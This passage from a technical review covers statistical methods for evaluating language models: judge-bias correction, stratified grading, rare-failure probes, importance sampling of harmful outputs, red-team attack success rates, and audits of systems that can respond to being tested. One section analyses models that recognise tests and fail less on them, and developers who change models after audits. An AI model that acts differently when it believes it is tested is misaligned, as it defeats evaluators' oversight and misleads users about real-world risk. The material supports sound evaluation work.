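Some evaluators may prefer to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's errors directly. If a judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good answers, and flags 14% of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 12%. But the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a few human grades. If they estimated that the judge wrongly flags 8% of good answers instead of 5%, the result would fall to 8.3%.

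Their method estimates all three rates together and keeps the judge's two error rates within plausible ranges calculated from the human grades. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't stratify. A version stratified by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The reductions were largest when human grades were scarcest. However, if a true error rate lies outside its range, the estimate is biased, and collecting more automatic grades won't remove the bias.

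### Sampling gains and estimation gains

An evaluator can use judge scores before the human grading, to form strata, or afterwards, to correct the average. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested whether doing both is worthwhile. They simulated the grading with existing human grades from three datasets of preferences between model answers and from AttributedQA, in which people checked whether the cited sources supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. In the main comparisons, the evaluator could see a quarter of the human grades.

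Their baseline sorts the answers into ten bins by judge score, draws the same proportion from each bin for human grading, and averages the human grades. This lowered the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on the preference data compared with sampling without bins. On AttributedQA, it more than halved the error for over half of the systems. The benefit disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores before forming the bins.

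After stratifying, even the best possible linear correction, with coefficients calculated from the complete human grades, lowered the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Without stratification, a fitted linear correction on the preference data lowered it by 5.5% to 38%. Stratification and correction both use the score, and once every answer in a bin has a similar score, the score can't explain much of the variation within the bin.

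Changing the number of human grades per bin had larger effects. When the researchers set the numbers according to the judge's own uncertainty, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave the answers in the top bin scores of almost 1, so the rule cut that bin from 25 human grades to five. But people found only 77% of those answers supported by their sources. Overconfidence seems to be the general problem. Pushing the judge's probabilities towards 0 and 1 increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

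Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, also reduced error more by choosing where to collect human responses than by correcting the average. They studied opinion surveys in which a language model predicts people's answers and the researcher divides a fixed number of human responses among the questions. The correction alone lowered the mean squared error by 3.6% in one dataset and 1.5% in the other. Moving responses to questions the model predicted badly brought the total reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. They identified those questions from past surveys, so they did not need a pilot.

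### The cost of a pilot

An evaluator without such records can use a pilot, but Neyman allocation then gives no more of the budget to a stratum whose pilot answers all pass. In a replay on a collection of online comments, Morikawa and colleagues found that using the variances from a small pilot directly could increase the error more than tenfold, and that an equal split among the strata was far safer.

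TS-Neyman replaces the best guess of each stratum's variance with a random draw from its plausible values given the data. It takes the next item from the stratum where, based on the drawn values, another item would reduce error the most, then updates and repeats. A stratum with only three grades has a wide range of plausible variances, so the draw will sometimes be high and the stratum will be sampled again. In the replay, TS-Neyman stayed within about 8% of the best allocation and beat the equal split by 7% to 14%.

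Reusing the pilot grades in the final average can also bias that average. Suppose 10% of the answers in a stratum fail, and the evaluator grades five answers as a pilot. If all five pass, which happens 59% of the time, the evaluator stops and records a failure rate of zero. Otherwise the evaluator grades 45 more and averages all 50. Over many repetitions, the recorded rate averages 4.7%, less than half the true rate, because further grading pulls down the high rates from pilots with failures but never corrects the zeros.

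Liu, Zou and colleagues measured both problems on AttributedQA, with pilots that used about a fifth of the budget. Allocation based on pilot results, with all grades pooled, beat the simple baseline for 14 of the 19 systems. But allocation based only on judge scores, with the same pilot grades in the pool, had lower error for all 19. Pooling biased some of the pilot-based estimates by up to 1.8 points, and their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 75% to 91% of the time. They also tried two unbiased ways of using the pilot grades. One beat the baseline for one system, and the other for none.

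Averaging the pilot-based and score-based allocations worked better. It gave a lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, although its intervals still covered the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, averaging helped in only one of eight comparisons. Using a pilot also requires assuming that the system behaves the same way in both stages, which a responsive system may not do.

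Whether active selection appears to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. The same researchers adapted RobustASI, a published method that uses a pilot to choose individual answers for grading. Their version beat uniform selection within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the ten-bin baseline for only four.

### Grades for comparing systems

A better estimate of each system's score doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems. On AttributedQA, the allocation based on judge uncertainty improved the estimates for most systems, but with 100 grades per system it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. With 350 grades per system, those rates fell to 0.7% and 0.2%.

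If an old and a new version of a model give the same answer to a prompt, the evaluator doesn't need to grade that answer, because its grade cancels out of the difference between the versions' scores. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) identify all such answers before any grading. To make matches more common, they generate the two versions' answers in a linked way that doesn't change how likely either version is to give any particular answer.

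In tests with two small language models and automatic judges, this removed 56% and 90% of the grades that were still needed after grading identical answers only once. With independently generated answers, it removed almost none. It also removes fewer grades as training moves the new version further from the old one. An evaluator who wants the old version's score as well as the differences needs every grade.

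### Repeated runs and new items

Some of the budget can also go to running the same item again. While new items remain, repeats are worthwhile only if a new item costs more than a repeat. How much more it must cost depends on how much results vary between runs of the same item.

Let c be the extra cost of creating a new item, measured in runs. A budget of B runs then pays for B/(c + R) items with R runs each, and the variance is

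(c + R) × (σ² + μ/R) / B

As before, σ² is the variance of success rates between items and μ is the average variance within an item. Comparing R = 1 with R = 2 shows that a second run is worth its cost when c exceeds 2σ²/μ.

If a model passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, σ² is 0.09 and μ is 0.15. A second run of each item is then worthwhile if creating an item costs more than 1.2 times as much as a run. If the success rates are 98% and 2%, creating an item would have to cost more than 23 times as much as a run, because a repeat almost always gives the same result. When experts grade every answer, each run is expensive, so c is small, which favours new items.

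Once the evaluator has run every item in a fixed benchmark, only repeats can reduce the error in the average over those items. Items with more variable results need more repeats. An item that the model passes half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for one that it passes 95% of the time, so Neyman allocation gives the first item 2.3 times as many runs.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing an average of eight to 64 runs per task, using 8.7 million responses from six language models, with 1,024 runs of every problem. Each comparison started with an equal pilot on every task. Using the pilot's variances directly to divide the remaining runs lowered the variance of the benchmark score by only 5.7% to 8.5% compared with equal repetition, even when the pilot size was chosen in hindsight. The gain was small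 for the same reason as with human grades. A task with a 90% success rate passes every run of a four-run pilot about two-thirds of the time, and then appears to need no more runs.

Their own method combines the pilot results from all tasks. If many tasks in a benchmark turn out to be uncertain, it treats a perfect pilot on one of them as weaker evidence that the model never fails there. This lowered the variance by 12.8% on average at eight runs per task and by 33.6% at 64. Perfect knowledge of every task's success rate would have lowered it by about 60%. The method avoids the bias from pooling by fixing the pilot's weight in advance and giving every task at least one new run after the pilot.

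The pilot also takes time, because the second stage can't be settled until the slowest pilot run has finished. Shen, Li and colleagues reduce the wait by starting some likely second-stage runs early. With eight runs per task, their method still took longer than reaching similar precision with extra uniform runs, but it was faster with 16 or more.

Better allocation of repeats makes the score on the existing tasks more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new tasks. For one small model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, 32 runs per problem left a margin of ±1.85 points. If the model's success rates on such problems have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin for predicting its average on new problems of the same kind would be at least ±12.5 points, however many times the evaluator ran the original 30.

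## Audit probes for rare failures

The designs described so far aim at an accurate average, but an evaluator can have an accurate average and still learn nothing about a rare failure. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one interaction in 10,000, and an evaluator tests 3,000 interactions drawn at random. The estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 0.018 percentage points, which would be excellent for a benchmark score but is almost twice the true rate of 0.01%. About three in four such samples of 3,000 contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. The others give at least 0.033%, more than three times the true rate.

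If a failure has a small probability p, estimating p from n random probes gives a standard error of about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 observed failures, which means about a million probes when p is 1 in 10,000.

Some methods that save money on benchmarks make rare failures even harder to find. Adaptive tests and Ndzomga's filter both skip tasks that nearly every agent passes, but a failure that appears once in 10,000 runs would usually occur on those tasks.

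### Detection probability and the rule of three

If the probes are independent random draws, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 26% for 3,000 probes and 63% for 10,000. A 95% chance takes about 30,000.

A sample without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the left side is nearly e^(−np), and since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the limit is

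p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an evaluator who finds no failures in 3,000 probes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That bound is ten times the true rate in the example, and at that rate a system with a million interactions a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

The rule holds only if the draws are independent. If the 3,000 probes are ten variants each of 300 randomly drawn templates, and all variants of a template pass or fail together, the evaluator has only 300 independent results and the limit rises to 1%. Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. A model grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure, so people need to check the answers it flags. This takes little work because it flags few answers. Finding the failures it missed among the answers it passed is as hard as the original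 problem.

### Finding failures and bounding their number

Over-sampling interactions that are likely to be failures finds more failures but leaves fewer probes for the rest. Suppose a log holds a million interactions, 100 of them failures, and a screening tool flags 10,000 interactions, including 90 of the failures. The table shows four ways to allocate 3,000 probes. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on failures among the 990,000 unflagged interactions if the probes there find none.

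| Flagged / unflagged probes | Failures found on average | Chance of finding any | Limit on unflagged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 30 / 2,970) | 0.3 | 26% | about 1,000 |
| 500 / 2,500 | 4.5 | 99% | about 1,190 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 18 | almost 100% | about 2,970 |
| 3,000 / 0 | 27 | almost 100% | none |

With 2,000 probes on flagged cases, the evaluator gets about 18 failures to study and can estimate the number in the flagged group at about 90, give or take 40. But the 1,000 probes on unflagged cases will almost certainly find no failures, which only puts an upper limit of 0.3% on that group's failure rate. The simple random sample usually finds no failures, but its upper limit is lower, at 0.1%.

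The second row is a better compromise than either alternative. Moving 500 probes to the flagged cases almost guarantees that the evaluator will find a failure they can study, and the limit on the unflagged cases is only about a fifth higher than under random sampling. This advantage depends on the tool being good, and the evaluator doesn't know beforehand that it catches 90 of 100 failures. If it caught only one, the 500 flagged probes would probably find nothing, but the limit on the unflagged cases would still be valid because it comes from a random sample of them.

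No split of 3,000 probes can confirm that the tool misses only ten failures. Even showing that it misses fewer than 100 would take nearly 30,000 probes of unflagged interactions, with no failures found.

### Importance sampling of model outputs

A language model's response to a prompt is a random draw, and a harmful response may be rare even when the prompt asks for one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

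Importance sampling estimates such probabilities with fewer draws. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), summed over the k responses drawn

The estimate is the average of h(x)p(x)/q(x) over responses drawn from the altered model, where h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that response. This applies the idea behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to a pool of all possible responses. Suppose the original model gives harmful responses once in 10,000 draws and the altered model gives them half the time, in the same proportions to one another. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws will be harmful, so the estimate will be about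 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001.

The method works badly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original has two equally common kinds of harmful response, and the altered model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 2,000 draws. In 78% of samples of 500 draws, the second kind never appears, so the estimate is about half the true value and nothing in the sample reveals the error. In the other 22%, the estimate is at least two and a half times the true value.

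Angell and colleagues build the altered model by measuring how the original model's internal activity differs between safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference to the original's activity as it writes. To keep the two models close, the researchers can blend the models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first part of the response. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws.

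They checked the method with 10,000 plain draws per request, which is too few to verify failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000, and they left out of the comparison any request for which those draws contained no harmful answer. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model available only through an API.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An auditor therefore has to sample prompts as well as responses.

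### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend on a rare input. They compared methods for estimating how often a particular token, one of the word fragments that language models read and write, would be a model's top choice. Their models had one to four layers, tiny by current standards, and their inputs were built from randomly drawn tokens. To establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

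"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with a method that works without any examples of the rare event. The second method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, which turns 65,000 observations into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour, so it could fail completely if the trigger is well hidden.

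Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this happens often for the rarest tokens, and the estimate is then exactly zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate, since uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method was more accurate in two of three small models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could score better because of its tendency to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer to overestimate its probability.

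Larger models need a more efficient search. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed, using early runs to learn which versions cause errors. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Plain random sampling would need 10 million to 100 million runs to be as precise. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

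Another approach splits the rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts, and the 100 longest responses exceeded 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts that produced those responses, keeping a change only if the new response also exceeded 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated this process twice, with the longest tenth of responses exceeding 1,719 tokens the first time and 8,118 the second. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

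This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in that many runs, while the chain produced hundreds. Many of these came from closely related prompts, so they carry less information than independent draws. In four comparisons, the average of five repeated estimates agreed with plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for events rarer than those in the comparisons.

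The probability also depends on where the random prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generated theirs from the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of more than 50. They present the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

All these methods reach the rare event, or an artificial version of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be from a sample of perhaps 1,000, even if nothing went wrong in the sample. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful output on a single try. This probability can be measurable even if the query has never produced a harmful output.

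They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that many distributions have tails of roughly this form, but it doesn't guarantee that a given sample reaches far enough into the tail.

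In practice, the assumption means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent of the worst probability by a constant. If the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5:

| Number of queries | Typical worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | sample |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | sample |
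| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | forecast |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the sample. If the worst of 1,000 queries had a probability of 10^−4.5, about a third of the original value, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall to 0.3%, about a sixth of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. In most tests they chose one specific sentence as the harmful output, because its probability can be calculated directly. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce the harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time,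 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest ten.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least three orders of magnitude. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use because it counted any answer that contained a key ingredient or term, and its average error was a factor of about 1.5.

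The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their requests. Their largest forecasts of the worst query covered 90,000 queries, while a deployed model may receive billions. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, with good agreement, but they used 30% of a set of rewordings to predict the other 70%, which hardly tests extrapolation to a larger scale.

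### Stopping an audit early

Auditors who grade cases one at a time want to stop once the answer is clear, but doing so with an ordinary significance test inflates the error rate. An auditor who checks the result after every case, and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, will eventually report a problem in a system that has none.

A betting test limits false alarms however often the auditor checks the results and however they choose the next case. The auditor starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the system is good enough, at odds that would be fair if the system only just met the standard. If the claim is true, the chance that the auditor's total ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and reject the claim at £20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

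Suppose the claim is that the system passes at least 83% of cases in every sizeable group, and the auditor bets that the rate is 63%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and each pass multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the true pass rate is 83%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Four failures in a row would take a £1 stake past £20. In a group where the system passes only 58% of cases, the stake typically reaches £20 after about 20 cases.

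*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applied tests of this kind to a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 judgments, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, an automated auditor used each graded case to learn where errors were likely, and it concentrated on the weak categories without being given the list of categories. It detected the problem more often than auditors that sampled evenly or followed a plan learned in advance. In simulations with no weak group, none of the tests reported one.

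The auditor's skill matters most when the system passes. In the simulations, weaker auditors often passed systems that did have a weak group. Each pass was a correct result for that audit, but it wasn't evidence that the system was reliable in general. Because the auditor seeks out hard cases, the graded answers can't be used to estimate the average score.

Early stopping also helps auditors detect differences between systems. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect a service that secretly sends 30% of queries to a different model. In simulations, the test took an average of 28 queries to detect a model of another size from the same family and 68 to detect a different model. It was still inconclusive after 200 queries when the two models' answers were very similar.

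These audits stop early because failures are common in the groups they test. Early stopping doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to show that failures are rare. The fastest way to reject the claim that at least 1 case in 10,000 fails is to bet that none do. Each pass then multiplies the stake by 1/0.9999, so £1 grows to £20 after about 30,000 clean cases, the same number the rule of three gives. A single failure loses the whole stake. A more cautious bet keeps part of the stake after a failure but needs even more clean cases.

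### Hand-written hostile prompts

In red teaming, people or programs write prompts designed to make a system fail. Like many safety tests, it uses neither random samples nor computed probabilities. A single prompt that causes a failure proves that the failure exists, while a random sample of 3,000 prompts might miss it. The prompts also make a good regression test, since a developer can run them again after a fix. If a system fails on 40 of 500 such prompts, that result exactly describes those 500, apart from run-to-run variation.

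The 8% describes only this list of prompts, because nobody knows how likely the author was to write each one. Writing more prompts about the attacks that worked could raise it to 30% without any change in the system. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply when the system passes every prompt. If a system passes 3,000 hand-written prompts, its failure rate among real users could still be above 0.1%, and passing another 3,000 written the same way wouldn't rule that out. Testing a random 300 of the 3,000 gives a valid estimate of the failure rate, but only for the list.

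Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often don't support the conclusions drawn from them, because the figures measure different things or measure them poorly. A difference in the number of attempts is enough to cause this. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a success rate of 1% if the tester tries once and 63% if the tester tries 100 times and counts any success. If two systems are tested with the same prompts, number of attempts and grader, the difference between their success rates is meaningful for those prompts, though other prompts might reverse it.

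Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for hostile inputs can produce an estimate of the failure rate if the evaluator can calculate how likely the search was to choose each input, relative to the input's frequency in the population of interest. A program that draws prompts from a known distribution can meet this condition, but a person writing prompts by hand can't. The evaluator can still combine hand-written prompts with a random sample by treating them as a separate stratum and running all of them. If 40 of 500 hand-written prompts fail and 3,000 random draws from a log of real use produce no failures, the evaluator can report 40 known failures and, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1% in the log.

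## Theory of sampling when the system can respond

Both the proof that a random draw is unbiased and the minimax argument for random selection assume that each outcome yₖ is a fixed number. This assumption fails when the system responds to its tests, and simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### The bias from recognised tests

Each item has two possible outcomes, one in real use and one when the evaluator runs it as a test, and the evaluator observes only the second. The inclusion probabilities still cancel, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased for the pool's failure rate under test, but not for its failure rate in real use. Testing the whole pool doesn't correct this.

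Suppose the system recognises a share r of the items as tests. It fails at rate t on those, and at rate d in real use and on tests it doesn't recognise. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on

(1 − r)d + rt

Subtracting d leaves a bias of r(t − d), which doesn't depend on the number of probes. If d is 5%, t is zero and r is 80%, the estimate converges on 1%.

| Probes | 95% interval around an estimate of 1% | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
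|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.99 | 4.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.31 | 4.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98% to 1.02% | 0.01 | 4.00 |

With 10,000 probes, the estimate is precise but wrong, and about as accurate as one from 30 probes that the system can't recognise. A sample of 100 probes gives some warning, since its interval would contain the true 5% about 63% of the time, whereas the interval from 1,000 probes or more almost never would.

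These figures come from the formula, not from experiments, and they assume that recognisable items are no more dangerous than the rest. If the recognisable 80% accounted for every failure in real use, the estimate would be zero. The bias can also be positive, with t exceeding d, if an agent believes a test is fiction and does things in it that it would never do for a customer.

An evaluator who knew r and t could undo the bias by calculating (estimate − rt)/(1 − r). With t at zero, an estimate of 1% becomes 3.3% if r is 70%, 5% if r is 80%, and 10% if r is 90%. The evaluator can't tell from the test results which is right, because a system that fails 1% of the time everywhere produces the same data as one that fails 5% of the time and recognises 80% of its tests. Any number the evaluator reports will be at least 2 percentage points off for one of those two systems. The evaluator has to get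 the missing information from another source, such as experiments that measure how often models recognise tests.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a new version recognises 90% of tests and the old one recognised 50%, the measured failure rate drops from 2.5% to 0.5% even though the failure rate in real use hasn't changed. The rule of three also gives a weaker bound. If the system recognised 80% of 3,000 clean probes and always passed those, only about 600 could have revealed a failure, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

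Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related bound for systems whose failures depend on some feature that is common in real use and rare in tests. Suppose the feature appears in a share ε of test items and a share δ of real interactions, and raises the failure rate by L wherever it appears. The proof compares this system with a safe one. The two behave identically until the feature turns up, so an evaluator who never draws it can't tell them apart. With m random test items, the average error for at least one of the two systems must be no less than

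(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If the feature appears in half of real interactions and raises the failure rate there by 10 points, it adds 5 points overall. If it appears in one test item in 10,000, then 1,000 probes leave an error of at least 1.1 points, and 30,000 probes lower that bound to 0.06 points. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only when the evaluator can expect to draw about one such item or fewer. It gives no useful bound in the earlier example, where about 2,000 of the 10,000 probes escape recognition. There the evaluator sees failures but doesn't know how many probes could have produced one.

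### Neyman allocation on a responsive system

Neyman allocation sends probes to the strata where outcomes vary most. If the system recognises tests mainly in the most dangerous stratum, the outcomes there will look uniform and the stratum will get few probes.

The earlier pool has 7,000 low-risk, 2,500 medium-risk and 500 high-risk prompts, with failure rates of 2%, 20% and 50% in real use, or 8.9% overall. Suppose the system recognises 96% of the high-risk prompts, which are often the most obvious tests, and passes all of those, but recognises none of the low-risk or medium-risk prompts. The high-risk failure rate under test is then 2%, and the estimate for the pool converges on 6.5%.

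How the budget is split doesn't change this 2.4-point bias, because a stratified estimate weights each stratum by its size. But the split affects the evaluator's chance of noticing that something is wrong, which the table shows for 400 probes.

| Allocation | High-risk probes | Chance of seeing any high-risk failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, using variation in real use | 45 | 60% |
| Proportional | 20 | 33% |
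| Neyman, using variation under test | 14 | 25% |

A small pilot can make the problem even worse, because an evaluator who relies on its results will usually run no further high-risk prompts. The calculated standard error falls from 1.12 points to 1.03 because the high-risk stratum seems more predictable. Requiring a minimum number of probes in every stratum limits the damage. This argument is also a derivation, and it applies equally to any adaptive design that moves away from items that look safe.

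### Changing the model after the audit

A developer can also respond after the test, by finding out which items the auditor used and then changing the model. Computer scientists have studied this mainly for fairness audits of classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no decision on each case, such as a loan application. These audits usually measure the demographic parity gap, which is the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in another.

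*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) sets out the framework that later papers use. The auditor knows what type of model the company has, but not which one, and can ask for its decision on any case. After the audit, the company may switch to another model of the same type as long as it gives the same answers on the audited cases, because the auditor could detect any other change by repeating the questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a chosen tolerance of the true value for every model the company could switch to.

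This is much harder than estimating the gap of the current model. Suppose one group has 10,000 applicants and everyone knows that the company rejects all applicants in the other group. By a standard inequality, 24 random applicants are enough to estimate the first group's approval rate to within 25 points, with 90% confidence. But if the company can switch to any pattern of decisions, the auditor has to check at least 5,000 applicants to guarantee the same tolerance after the switch. With fewer checks, the company can still change more than half of the decisions, so the approval rate could fall anywhere in a range more than 50 points wide.

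Knowing the type of model can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the company approves everyone above some income, and there are 1,000 possible incomes, about ten questions can locate the cut-off, each one halving the range. Those answers determine all the others, so the company cannot change any of them. For a general list of possible models, Yan and Zhang describe a procedure that needs the fewest questions in the worst case. They also prove, under a standard assumption, that even approximating that number is computationally intractable.

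### Why no strategy beats random sampling

The income rule leaves no room for change because its answers depend on one another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider the opposite extreme, a type of model so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions at all. They prove that the range of gaps still open to the company after the audit is

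2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor checked. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the range without an audit is 2.

The proof relies on the fact that, with such a flexible model, the answer on one case gives no information about any other. The gap is largest if the model approves every unchecked applicant in the first group and rejects every unchecked one in the second, and smallest if it does the reverse. Moving between these extremes changes the first group's approval rate by 1 − s₁ and the second's by 1 − s₀, and the two changes add up to the formula. Since the formula depends only on the number of cases checked in each group, a random sample with the same numbers from each group leaves just as wide a range of possible gaps as the best adaptive selection.

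Random sampling is as good as any other strategy here because they all fail. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the remaining range is 1.8 out of 2. Suppose the company approves exactly half of the checked applicants in both groups. After a switch, either group's approval rate could be anything from 5% to 95%, so the gap could reach 90 points even though the audit found perfect equality. To shrink the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95% of each group.

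The result assumes that there are finitely many cases and that the auditor knows which group each belongs to. It also assumes that the company answers truthfully during the audit and sticks to those answers later. Most importantly, it assumes that the model can fit any labelling. An auditor who knows nothing about the model's type is in the same position, because they cannot rule out any pattern of decisions.

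The paper goes further and concludes that large models in current use can't be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. The support for this is weaker, because it comes from a corollary about models that fit the audited cases and make few errors elsewhere. As printed, the corollary's lower limit on the range is never above zero when the auditor checks the same share of each group. In experiments on three tabular datasets, with random audits of 10% of the cases, more flexible models did have more room for change, and some tree-based models came close to the theoretical maximum. But on two of the three datasets, the versions that predicted best on new data were fairly inflexible, and Godinot and colleagues describe the models an honest company would probably choose as straightforward to audit.

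### Budget and group size

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much the company can always widen the gap, even if the auditor makes the best possible choice of cases. Let N be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B the number of cases the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group. The company can widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

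or by nothing if B is at least N. Suppose a company approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 10 points. The 400 rejections in the first group and the 500 approvals in the second could all go the other way, so N is 900. An auditor who checks 200 cases leaves room for the gap to grow by at least 70 points.

To reach that minimum, an auditor must pick only cases whose reversal would widen the gap. Randomly selecting 100 cases from each group would leave room for 81 points on average. The table shows why this is consistent with the finding that no strategy beats random sampling, although the two seem to conflict.

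| 200 checked cases | Room for the gap to widen (points) | Room to move the other way (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from each group | 81 | 99 | 180 |
| 100 from each group, chosen to prevent widening | 70 | 110 | 180 |

Choosing the cases carefully leaves the gap less room to widen but equally more room to move the other way, because the total must stay at 180 points under the 2024 theorem. This helps an auditor who is only worried about a wider gap. But it would also let the company reverse the gap completely, to 100 points in favour of the second group.

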